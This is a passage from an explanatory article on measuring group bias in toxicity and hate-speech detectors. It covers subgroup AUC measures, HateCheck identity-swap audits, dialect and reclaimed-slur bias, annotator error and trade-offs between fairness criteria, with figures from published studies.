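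Here the detector ranks only one pair in the wrong order, scoring a harmless post about the group at 0.6 and a toxic post not about the group at 0.5. At a threshold of 0.55, it flags half of the harmless posts about the group and no other harmless posts. It also misses half of the toxic posts not about the group, but none of the toxic posts about it. The overall AUC of 0.94 barely reflects this difference, and the subgroup AUC doesn't reflect it at all.

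Together, the measures also help identify the fault. The detector ranks posts about the group perfectly, but it scores them all too high. A threshold of 0.65 for posts about the group and 0.35 for the rest would classify all eight correctly, if the site could identify which posts were about the group. No threshold could fully correct a low subgroup AUC, because the detector would be scoring some harmless posts about the group higher than toxic ones.

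The average equality gap compares posts with the same gold label. For toxic posts it is

positive average equality gap = 1/2 − P(a toxic other post scores higher than a toxic post about the group)

The negative gap is the same calculation for harmless posts. Both gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5, and a value above zero means posts about the group tend to score higher. In the example, a toxic post from the other posts outscores a toxic post about the group in one of four comparisons, so the positive gap is 0.25. Both harmless posts about the group outscore both other harmless posts, so the negative gap is 0.5, the maximum.

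Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, whose developers had tried to reduce the bias. On the template sentences, the results for four of the terms were:

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative gap, version 1 | Negative gap, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
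| Gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence from the rest of the set more than half the time. The sixth version corrected most of these mistakes by scoring harmless sentences with these words below most of the toxic ones. But the negative gap hardly changed, so these sentences still scored higher than other harmless sentences.

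The researchers also used about 1.8 million real comments, including 450,000 that people had labelled with the identities mentioned. Human labellers can pick up references such as "same-sex marriage" that a word list would miss. The researchers found more bias on the real comments than on the templates, and it was strongest for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people. The sixth version did better than the first on comments under 100 characters, where its developers had added most of the new training data, but the two versions differed much less on the full set.

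### Why pinned AUC failed

Dixon and colleagues originally proposed a single threshold-free measure called pinned AUC. It is the AUC calculated on a mixture of equal numbers of posts about a group and posts drawn from the whole test set. Two years later, in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs: subgroup, BPSN, BNSP and the AUC of the general sample. The flaw is that the weights, which are the numbers of pairs of each kind, depend on how many of the group's posts are toxic.

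The eight posts above illustrate the problem if the four other posts stand in for the general sample. Each kind of pair then has the same weight, and pinned AUC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.94. If the scores follow the same pattern but three-quarters of the group's posts are harmless, BPSN pairs make up 40 percent of all pairs, and pinned AUC falls to 0.90. If only a quarter are harmless, BPSN pairs make up 13 percent, and pinned AUC rises to 0.97. BPSN AUC is 0.75 in all three cases.

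The team found the same effect with the first version of Perspective. Removing half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay" raised pinned AUC for that term from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model hadn't changed. On real comments, this effect could make a detector look least biased about the groups that attract the most abuse. In the team's data, 28 percent of comments mentioning gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8 percent of all comments.

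*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) still used pinned AUC in an audit of five commercial moderation services, but avoided the main distortion by balancing hateful and harmless posts within every group. Even with this balance, a low pinned AUC doesn't show whether harmless posts score too high or abusive ones too low, which the separate AUCs would.

### Differences between groups or between posts

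Even a correctly calculated gap may arise only because posts about one group are harder to classify than posts about another, or because more of them should be flagged, rather than because of how the detector treats the group.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three safety models on sentences from web pages. LlamaGuard flagged 38.1 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 30.1 percent of sentences mentioning women and 19.4 percent of those mentioning men. The other two models showed gaps in the same direction. The researchers conclude that these systems over-flag sentences about marginalised groups.

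These figures are the share of all sentences that were flagged, however, not false-positive rates. Every sentence had already been flagged by at least one of four filters used to clean training data for language models. One filter, a list of sexual words, matched 76.8 percent of the sentences about transgender people but only 48.5 percent of those about cisgender people, so the two sets of sentences probably differed in content. Of the sentences about Central Americans, the list matched 99.3 percent and LlamaGuard flagged 95.9 percent. LlamaGuard also flags sexual content, so it is hard to say how much of its rate is due to that content and how much to the people named.

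In a separate check of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3 percent of those the safety models flagged. This suggests many flags were wrong, although the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The check doesn't show whether wrong flags were more common for some groups than for others.

Hartmann and colleagues used labelled posts, so they could calculate error rates. In one set of 400 posts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless posts. Moderation was generally most accurate for posts about women. But as the researchers point out, such comparisons assume that the posts about each group are equally difficult to classify, and a dataset with more borderline posts about one group would produce a gap even if the service treated every group alike.

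### Swapping the group's name

An identity-swap test removes this problem by using the same sentences for every group. Some of these tests only check whether the detector's answer changes. Marchiori Manerba and Tonelli (2021), in *Fine-Grained Fairness Analysis of Abusive Language Detection Systems with CheckList*, generated sentences such as "Jane is Chinese" and "Jane is Egyptian" and counted a change in the prediction as a failure. A detector that flagged every sentence would pass this test. Sentences with gold labels are therefore better, because they let evaluators count wrong flags and misses separately.

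HateCheck allows this because 421 of its templates have a version for each of its seven groups. Röttger and colleagues reported the accuracy of their four systems on these cases, in percent:

| Target group | BERT (Davidson data) | BERT (Founta data) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
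| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

These figures combine hateful and harmless statements, but we can still use them to calculate limits on the share of hate missed. Of the 421 templates, 325 are hateful. The first BERT model classified 147 of the statements about women correctly. Even if all 147 were hateful, it missed at least 55 percent of the hate against women. For every other group, it missed at most 40 percent of the hate, even if all its errors were on hateful statements.

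The second BERT model did worst on statements about disabled people, so the group a model handles worst probably depends on its training data. SiftNinja's results are nearly equal across groups, but only because it flagged almost nothing. A program that never flagged anything would be 22.8 percent accurate for every group, so equal accuracy does not show that a system protects those groups well.

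The ranking of the groups also changes with language. When Röttger and colleagues ran their multilingual model on the later versions of HateCheck, its score in French was 56.4 for gay people and 70.9 for women. The lowest score in Italian was for disabled people, at 64.4, and the lowest in Mandarin was for Black people, at 66.7. Women had the highest score in both French and Mandarin.

### The 2026 audit of four language models

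*Same Sentence, Different Construct* used the same 421 templates to test four recent language models in September 2026. Its authors, Wang and Song, asked each model to label a statement as hateful or non-hateful, state its confidence and give a brief reason. They measured each group's excess error:

excess error of group g = (1/n) × Σₜ (eₜg − mean of eₜₕ over the other six groups h)

Here n is the number of templates, and eₜg is 1 if the model misclassified template t when it named group g, and 0 otherwise. If a model misses a hateful template when it names women and when it names only one of the other six groups, that template contributes 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 for women. Wang and Song averaged these differences separately over the 325 hateful templates to get excess misses, and over the 96 harmless ones to get excess wrong flags.

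| Model | Balanced accuracy on all of HateCheck | Hateful templates with different answers for different groups | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

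MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy but the smallest gap between groups, while DeepSeek had the highest accuracy and the second-largest gap. Hy4's gap amounts to about 27 extra misses among 325 statements. Across the 2,563 hateful cases in the full suite, 27 misses lower balanced accuracy by half a point, so they would be hard to notice in the overall score. Hy4 also missed more hate against immigrants, with an excess of 2.9 points. For all other groups and models, the intervals for excess misses included zero.

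Many of the missed statements were blunt. Hy4 classified "Women are just so sickening" as non-hateful but flagged the same sentence about each of the other groups.

Wang and Song describe the gap as a failure of measurement invariance, a term from psychological testing. A test is invariant if it measures the same thing in the same way for every group. This matters for researchers who use a model to compare how much hate different groups receive. Suppose women and Muslims each receive 1,000 hateful posts, and a model catches 90 percent of those against women and 98 percent of those against Muslims. The researchers would count 900 and 980 and report a difference that doesn't exist. To correct the counts, they would need to know the model's recall for each group.

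#### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song compared the reason a model gave when it missed a hateful statement about women with the reasons it gave when it correctly flagged other versions of the same sentence. They used keyword patterns to find cases where the stated reason was that the statement was personal or did not attack a group. For Hy4, DeepSeek and GLM, these cases made up 56 to 73 percent of missed statements but at most 7 percent of the correctly flagged versions. For example, Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of a specific individual, but described the version about trans people as aversion to a group.

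In 22 of the 30 templates compared for Hy4, the reason given for the missed version either denied there was an attack or treated it as personal, while at least one reason given for a flagged version mentioned protected status. The same was true of 9 of 16 templates for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

Wang and Song acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. The models' errors on HateCheck give further reason to doubt the stated reasons here. All four models misclassified the same 26 cases. In 24 of these, they wrongly flagged abuse aimed at individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck doesn't count as hate speech. The models therefore treated an insult to an individual as hateful in some cases and as a reason not to flag in others.

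The models have a partial defence, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, whereas a speaker who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention a group. A threat to murder "that woman" may therefore be less clearly about her group, even though the rest of the sentence is identical. HateCheck's annotators judged each sentence separately, so their agreement doesn't show that all seven versions mean the same thing. The defence doesn't apply to "Women are just so sickening", which is about the whole group. To find out how much of the gap it explains, researchers could calculate excess misses separately for statements about whole groups and about individuals.

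#### Adding a definition

Wang and Song repeated the test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt, in case the models had missed these statements because they lacked one. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics, but the gap remained. Hy4's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM's gap stayed almost the same. Neither drop was statistically significant. The intervals allow for a reduction of about four points as well as a slight increase, so the definition may have helped somewhat.

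The definition made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants. Its excess misses for this group rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it missed 13 statements it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants. HateCheck counts immigrants under national origin, which the definition does list, but the model did not apply that category to them. Anyone who writes a policy into a prompt should therefore name the groups it covers and rerun the test for each.

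Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers wouldn't solve the problem either, because the models were about as confident in their mistakes about women as in those about other groups.

#### Wrong flags

For harmless statements, by contrast, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the cases about Black people on the full suite and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. The number of harmless HateCheck cases per group ranges from 106 for immigrants and trans people to 178 for gay people, according to *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025). The groups with more cases have extra tests, including reclaimed slurs, which accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 wrong flags for Black people. On the templates shared by all seven groups, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

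Wang and Song conclude that most of the gaps in wrong flags came from the composition of the test. This seems right for GLM, but the evidence is weaker than for misses because only 96 of the shared templates are harmless. The remaining gap of 3.6 points amounts to about three and a half extra errors. With four models and seven groups, one or two of the 28 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. Even if the test's composition explains most of the gap, a platform that applied GLM to posts with reclaimed slurs would still remove some that it should keep.

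The audit covered only short English statements and four models from Chinese companies. It can't show whether the leading American models have the same gap, or how large the gap would be on real posts.

### Where these measures can mislead

#### Good rankings with unequal decisions

The threshold-free measures can all have perfect values even when a site treats groups very differently. Suppose all harmless posts score below 0.5, with the same pattern of scores for every group. Of the toxic posts about one group, half score 0.6 and half score 0.95, while all other toxic posts score 0.75 or 0.8. Every AUC is then 1, and both average equality gaps are 0. Yet at a threshold of 0.7, the detector misses half the toxic posts about that group and none of the others. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures reveal this kind of difference.

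Hartmann and colleagues found a similar mismatch in practice. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate generated by a language model, Perspective had an AUC of 82.9 percent. At the threshold they used, it wrongly flagged only 1.2 percent of harmless posts but missed 75.4 percent of hateful ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful posts. An evaluation for a particular site should therefore include each group's error rates at the threshold the site uses.

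#### The choice of comparison group

Excess error compares each group with the average of the others, so the seven values for a model always add up to zero. A high error rate for one group therefore lowers the excess error of the others, and a model that missed half the hate against every group would have no excess error for any of them. HateCheck also has no templates about men, white people or straight people. The audit can show that Hy4 misses more hate against women than against Muslims, but not whether it misses more against women than against men.

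In one experiment, Hartmann and colleagues compared each marginalised group with a dominant one. They used 34 pairs of neutral sentences, which can reveal whether a system scores harmless mentions of the groups unequally, but not whether it protects the groups unequally from abuse. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) reports that the gap in false-positive rates depends heavily on how evaluators sample or generate the test posts.

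#### Swaps that don't work

Replacing a group's name can produce an unnatural sentence. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, tried several ways of generating swaps automatically. One method turned a phrase about speaking Dutch into one about speaking "Latina", and another changed "coming out as female" to "coming out as young". Some swaps were also ungrammatical, because Dutch adjectives change their endings to match the noun. If a detector's answer changes after such a swap, the cause may be the strange wording rather than the group.

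Replacing one group's name with another can change what a sentence conveys, even if the result is grammatical. "All Moroccans should go back to their country" is a familiar form of hostility in the Netherlands, but the same sentence about Germans is not. Because the groups that hate speech targets vary by country, lists of groups don't transfer well between countries. Bauer and colleagues built their own list of 85 Dutch terms, which includes Moroccans but leaves out Sikhs, whom they considered irrelevant to hate speech in Dutch society.

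#### Small and overlapping groups

Measuring a gap in error rates between groups takes more data than measuring an overall rate. To distinguish a false-positive rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent with reasonable reliability, an evaluation needs about 430 harmless posts about each group, but HateCheck has at most 178 per group. Datasets of real comments can also have too few examples for some groups. Of the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, 2,499 were labeled "transgender", and only about 530 of those were toxic.

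Groups also overlap. A Black woman interviewed by Röttger and colleagues said she received abuse that was both racist and sexist, but HateCheck has no cases for combined identities. Suppose a test set has 100 harmless posts about women, ten of which are about Muslim women. If a detector wrongly flags five of those ten and 5 percent of the others, its false-positive rate is 9.5 percent for women overall but 50 percent for Muslim women. Reporting the smaller group separately would reveal the problem, but with only ten posts the true rate could be anywhere from about 24 to 76 percent.

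#### Measures that disagree

The ratio and the difference between two error rates can lead to opposite conclusions about which detector is fairer. Suppose one detector wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless posts about a group and 1 percent of other harmless posts, while a second wrongly flags 20 percent and 10 percent. The second looks fairer by ratio (2, against 3 for the first), but the first looks fairer by difference (2 percentage points, against 10 for the second). The first is clearly better for someone writing about the group, because it wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless posts about the group rather than 20 percent.

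Czarnowska and colleagues found disagreements of this kind when they applied a range of measures to models for sentiment analysis and name recognition. In one test, the gap in false-negative rates showed a clear bias affecting cisgender people, while the gap in false-positive rates showed none. They didn't test abuse detectors, but the measures are calculated the same way. They advise choosing a measure according to the harm at stake, using at least one based on decisions and one based on scores, and reporting the results for each group. A site that removes posts automatically would then look first at false positives at its own threshold, while a service meant to protect people from threats would look first at false negatives.

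## Unequal errors across the people who write posts

A detector can treat people unequally because of how they write, even if their posts name no group. Perspective once gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 percent. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, use this pair as an example because the two sentences mean the same thing in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Swapping group names can't expose this fault because neither sentence names a group. Evaluators have to compare error rates between groups of writers instead, but datasets seldom record who wrote each post.

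### Working out who wrote a post

Researchers therefore rely on a proxy, an observable trait that tends to go with group membership. For race, the usual proxy is dialect. In 2016, Blodgett and colleagues matched 59 million American tweets with census figures for the places they came from, and trained a model on which words go with which population. For a new tweet, the model estimates how much of the language is typical of Black, white, Hispanic or Asian areas. Other studies look for clues in profiles, such as non-binary pronouns, or survey people who agree to share their account names. A survey is the most direct method, but it reaches few people, and volunteers may write differently from everyone else.

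Dialect is only a loose guide to race. Many Black Americans don't write in African American English, or do so only in some settings, and *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) notes that non-Black people increasingly use it on social media. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between the model's estimates and Twitter users' self-reported race.

Errors in the proxy can shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless posts by Black writers and 10 percent of those by white writers. Suppose also that white people wrote 30 percent of the harmless posts that the proxy assigns to Black writers, and Black people wrote 5 percent of those it assigns to white writers. The measured rates would then be 17 and 10.5 percent, a gap of 6.5 points instead of 10.

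This calculation assumes that the misassigned posts are typical of the group their writers actually belong to. A dialect proxy breaks that assumption because it picks out the posts whose wording differs most from standard English, which may also be the posts a detector is most likely to flag. The proxy can therefore exaggerate the gap between Black and white writers as a whole, so its results are safest to read as results about dialect.

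### African American English in 2019

Sap and colleagues trained neural classifiers on the Davidson and Founta tweets and compared their errors on held-out tweets in each dialect:

| Training data and label | Dialect | Tweets wrongly given this label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, "offensive" | African American English | 46.3% | 94.3% |
| Davidson, "offensive" | White-aligned English | 9.0% | 87.5% |
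| Founta, "abusive" | African American English | 26.0% | 81.4% |
| Founta, "abusive" | White-aligned English | 4.5% | 82.7% |

The Davidson classifier was more accurate on African American English, even though its false-positive rate was five times as high for that dialect. More than three-quarters of the Davidson tweets are labeled "offensive", and the share is especially high among tweets in the dialect. Harmless tweets in the dialect are therefore too few for errors on them to lower accuracy much.

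The researchers then ran both classifiers on two outside collections, one of 56 million tweets sorted by estimated dialect and one of 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had stated their race. With dialect as a proxy for race, the Davidson classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7 percent for "offensive", against 18.5 percent for white-aligned tweets, a ratio of 2.1. By self-reported race, the averages were 20.0 percent for Black participants and 13.5 percent for white participants, a ratio of 1.5. The Founta classifier's ratios for "abusive" were almost the same. Only 374 of the 4,132 participants were Black, so the ratios by self-reported race are based on fewer people.

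Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a logistic regression model on each of five Twitter datasets. They applied the Blodgett model to users rather than single tweets, and kept people whose language averaged at least 80 percent Black-aligned or white-aligned. The two groups had written 1.1 million and 14.5 million tweets, respectively. The classifier trained on the Davidson data labelled 17.3 percent of Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5 percent of white-aligned ones. With a harassment dataset by Golbeck and colleagues, the rates were closer, at 3.2 and 2.3 percent. Only the racism label in the Waseem and Hovy data was applied significantly more often to white-aligned tweets, and the classifier gave that label to at most 0.3 percent of tweets.

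These figures are the shares of all tweets that were flagged, and the tweets had no gold labels, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in content. To limit such differences, the team compared only tweets containing the same word. A spelling of the n-word ending in "-a", which Black Americans mostly use innocuously, was fifteen times as common in the Black-aligned tweets. Among tweets with this word, the Davidson classifier labelled 57.8 percent of Black-aligned and 64.5 percent of white-aligned tweets as hate speech. But among tweets with the b-word, the Founta classifier labelled 7.4 percent of Black-aligned and 2.7 percent of white-aligned tweets as hate speech. Differences in vocabulary therefore explain part of the original gap, but apparently not all of it.

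#### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues suspected that annotators had misread the dialect when they labelled the training data. They asked online workers to rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. One set of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third had instructions to consider the author's likely race. For the tweets in African American English, the percentage of "yes" answers was:

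| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5 | 33.1 | 30.1 |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9 | 23.2 | 18.0 |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9 to 23.2 percent. The experiment shows that the label depends on what annotators know about the author, but not which label is right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of remedies, warns that information about the author can also feed annotators' prejudices.

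### Dialect and newer systems

These classifiers are long obsolete, but recent language models show a similar tendency. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 short messages in both standard and African American English and had 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, label each version as toxic or not. Eighteen of them labeled the African American English versions toxic more often. The average gap was 9 percentage points.

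Because the two texts in each pair have the same content, this test doesn't require gold labels or guesses about who wrote what. But the test is small, and 20 pairs cover little of what people post. The question also didn't include a moderation policy, so a platform can't use the gap to estimate how many extra posts it would remove. The gap matters more directly to researchers who use language models to label data, because the models' bias may carry over into the labels.

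Other systems err in the opposite direction. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They had GPT-5.4 translate 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests into five varieties of English:

| Variety | OpenAI's moderation service: recall | Open-source filter NSFW-T: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 30.0% | 15.6% |
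| African American | 26.9% | 32.4% |
| Chicano | 28.2% | 43.8% |
| Jamaican | 25.4% | 8.0% |

OpenAI's service missed more harmful requests when they were written in dialect. It wrongly flagged no more than 0.25 percent of harmless requests in any variety, so an audit that counted only false positives would have missed this disparity. Unfamiliar spelling explains some of the drop in recall. When Kim and colleagues added random typos that changed the text by a similar amount, recall fell by 1.2 points, compared with 3.1 for African American English. Recall also fell from 31.9 percent in standard German to 24.1 percent in Bavarian.

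No native speakers checked the translations, and requests for images differ from social media posts. Still, the results show that the direction of the bias depends on the system, so a finding about one detector can't replace a test of another. The same limit applies to *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), in which the open classifier toxic-bert scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average.

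### Reclaimed slurs

The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends partly on who writes it. Members of a group may use the word to express pride or friendship, while the same sentence from an outsider would be an insult. Chance and Chang audited how well nine systems distinguish the two uses: four general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama), four moderation systems (LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation model), and Perspective.

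The audit used 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word, from a dataset by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. The dataset's annotators belonged to the communities that had reclaimed the words. They assumed that each post's writer was also a member and judged whether the slur was reclaimed. The audit used the majority judgment as the gold label.

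About 59 percent of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be about 59 percent accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat this, and only with the longer of two prompts. Agreement with the gold labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word, while the best result for the n-word was 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three words.

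#### What the labels can support

The systems' low scores for the n-word may partly reflect disagreement among the annotators. Their Krippendorff's alpha on whether the word was reclaimed was −0.025, slightly worse than chance, so a system that reproduced one annotator's answers perfectly would have agreed with the others no better than chance. Alpha was higher for the b-word, at 0.21, which makes it easier to tell a good system from a poor one.

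The audit also treated every non-reclaimed use as derogatory, although some posts used the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette and others used the b-word for a dog. A system that correctly labeled these posts as not insulting could be marked wrong.

#### What the models learned about the speaker

Chance and Chang gave the general models two prompts, which differed in several ways:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
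|---|---|---|
| Role | Content moderation assistant | Expert in sociolinguistics and online communities |
| Author | Not mentioned | Assumed to belong to the community |
| "Reclaimed" and "derogatory" | Not defined | Defined |
| Types of context, such as quotation or sarcasm | Listed | Listed and defined |

With the second prompt, F1 for reclaimed uses rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. The definitions also changed between prompts, so the results don't show how much of the rise or fall came from the information about the author. With the first prompt, the models also answered a different question from the annotators, because only the annotators knew to assume that the author belonged to the community.

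ShieldGemma received no information about the author in either condition. Chance and Chang added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, and the model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the reductions were 0.15 and 0.13, so the model had mostly become more lenient about the word regardless of how it was used. A platform that adopted this wording would protect more reclaimed speech but also miss more real abuse.

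An older experiment separates the speaker's identity from the definitions. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, made 109 templates from tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and filled them with eight slurs. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5 percent of the resulting posts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4 percent if not. These are the results for Llama 2 on posts by group members, with the last column calculated from the other figures:

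| Prompt | Recall | Precision | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post and definition of harm | 0.90 | 0.19 | about 70% |
| Also states that the author belongs to the group | 0.92 | 0.18 | about 77% |
| Also gives four worked examples | 0.78 | 0.40 | about 21% |

Telling Llama 2 the author's identity didn't help until the prompt also showed how to use that information. GPT-3.5 improved when given the identity alone, from an F1 of about 0.30 to 0.39. Both models are several generations old, and the 2026 audit didn't include the leading models either, so we don't know how well the leading models use such information.

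Dorn and colleagues also report that the models did worst on posts whose wording made it clear that the author belonged to the group, with F1 scores of at most 0.24. The scores are probably this low because few of these posts were harmful. The published recall figures are consistent with only 15 harmful posts among the 464. If that is right, Llama 2 with the basic prompt wrongly flagged about 45 percent of the harmless posts in this subset, compared with 70 percent across all posts by group members.

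Perspective accepts only text, so it gives a post the same score whoever wrote it. Chance and colleagues asked their annotators whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, first if the author were from the community and then if the author were an outsider. For the n-word, Perspective's scores differed from the share of annotators saying yes by an average of 0.42 for community authors and 0.14 for outsiders. For the b-word, the figures were 0.18 and 0.22. The scores aren't true probabilities, but for n-word posts they clearly match the annotators' answers better when the author is assumed to be an outsider.

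### When the detector shares the annotators' mistake

An error rate measures how often a detector disagrees with the gold labels. If annotators misread one group's posts, a detector that learns the same mistake will appear to treat everyone equally.

Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 posts, of which 100 are abusive. Annotators recognise all the abuse but also label 90 harmless posts by group B as abusive. One detector copies the annotators exactly, and another is right about every post:

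| | Copies the annotators | Right about every post |
|---|---|---|
| Measured recall, group A | 100% | 100% |
| Measured recall, group B | 100% | 53% |
| Measured false-positive rate, both groups | 0% | 0% |
| True false-positive rate, group A | 0% | 0% |
| True false-positive rate, group B | 10% | 0% |

By the gold labels, the first detector is perfectly fair and the second misses nearly half of the abuse written by group B. A developer who chose the detector with the smaller gap in error rates would pick the one that wrongly flags group B's posts. Selecting for equal error rates therefore favors detectors that agree with the annotators, even where the annotators are wrong.

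The size of this effect is unknown, but Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests it could be large. When annotators knew the dialect, the share of tweets they rated as potentially offensive fell by about a fifth. More labels from the same kind of annotators would narrow the margins of error but would not reveal such a bias. Matched pairs can reveal it, as can a second set of labels from people who know the dialect. If the measured gap differs greatly between the two sets of labels, the original figure reflects the labels more than the detector.

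### Why fairness criteria conflict

Even with perfect gold labels, a detector usually can't be fair in every sense at once. Suppose it has the same recall and false-positive rate for two groups of writers, but one group writes more abuse:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that are abusive | 10% | 2% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Posts flagged | 12.5% | 6.5% |
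| Precision | 64% | 25% |

A harmless post has the same chance of a wrong flag in both groups. But three in four flags on group B's posts are wrong, compared with about one in three for group A. The reason is the same as for the fall in precision between a benchmark and ordinary posts. The four quantities are tied together by

false-positive rate = recall × prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) / precision

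To raise group B's precision to 64 percent at the same recall, the detector would have to cut the group's false-positive rate to 0.9 percent. It would then be more than five times as likely to flag a harmless post from group A as one from group B.

Chouldechova (2017) used this equation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* to show that precision, recall and the false-positive rate can't all be equal across groups when prevalence differs. The exceptions are a detector that never flags a harmless post and one that never catches any abuse. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score for abusive posts is the same in every group, and the average score for harmless posts is the same in every group.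 All three can hold only if prevalence is equal or the scores predict perfectly. Both results apply to classification in general, so better language models can't remove the conflict while they still make mistakes.

#### Choosing a criterion for each use

For automatic removal, the false-positive rate matters most, because it is the risk that someone loses a harmless post. Sap and colleagues report that the gaps in their two classifiers' false-positive rates violate equality of opportunity, a principle that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, and interpret the gaps as a sign of discriminatory impact. Recall also needs reporting, because a detector that misses abuse in one dialect gives less protection to the people who receive that abuse.

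For a review queue, calibration within groups is a more suitable criterion. A score of 0.6 should mean the same chance of abuse whoever wrote the post, or reviewers will spend their time on one group's harmless posts while another group's abusive posts wait. The company Northpointe made a similar argument for equal precision when it defended its scores for predicting reoffending against ProPublica journalists, who had objected that the scores produced more false positives for Black defendants. The scores could have equal precision across groups and still produce more false positives for Black defendants, because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

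Estimates of prevalence need errors that cancel out within each group. Judging by the flagged shares in the table above, group A appears to write about twice as much abuse as group B, when the true ratio is five to one. Scores calibrated within each group avoid this problem because their average equals the group's prevalence. Equal error rates do not avoid it, but they allow the same correction to be used for both groups. Subtracting 0.05 from each flagged share and dividing by 0.75 gives the true prevalence, which is 10 percent for group A and 2 percent for group B.

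Davidson and colleagues used another criterion, which requires a detector to flag the same share of each group's posts. The detector in the table would fail this test despite its equal error rates. The criterion is useful when there are no gold labels and there is good reason to think that prevalence is similar across groups. But as they acknowledge, a gap in flagging rates alone doesn't prove that the detector makes more mistakes about one group.

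Equalising precision or error rates often requires a separate threshold for each group. The platform would then have to know every writer's race or gender, or guess it from proxies, and a wrong guess would mean judging the writer's posts by the wrong threshold.

### What debiasing costs

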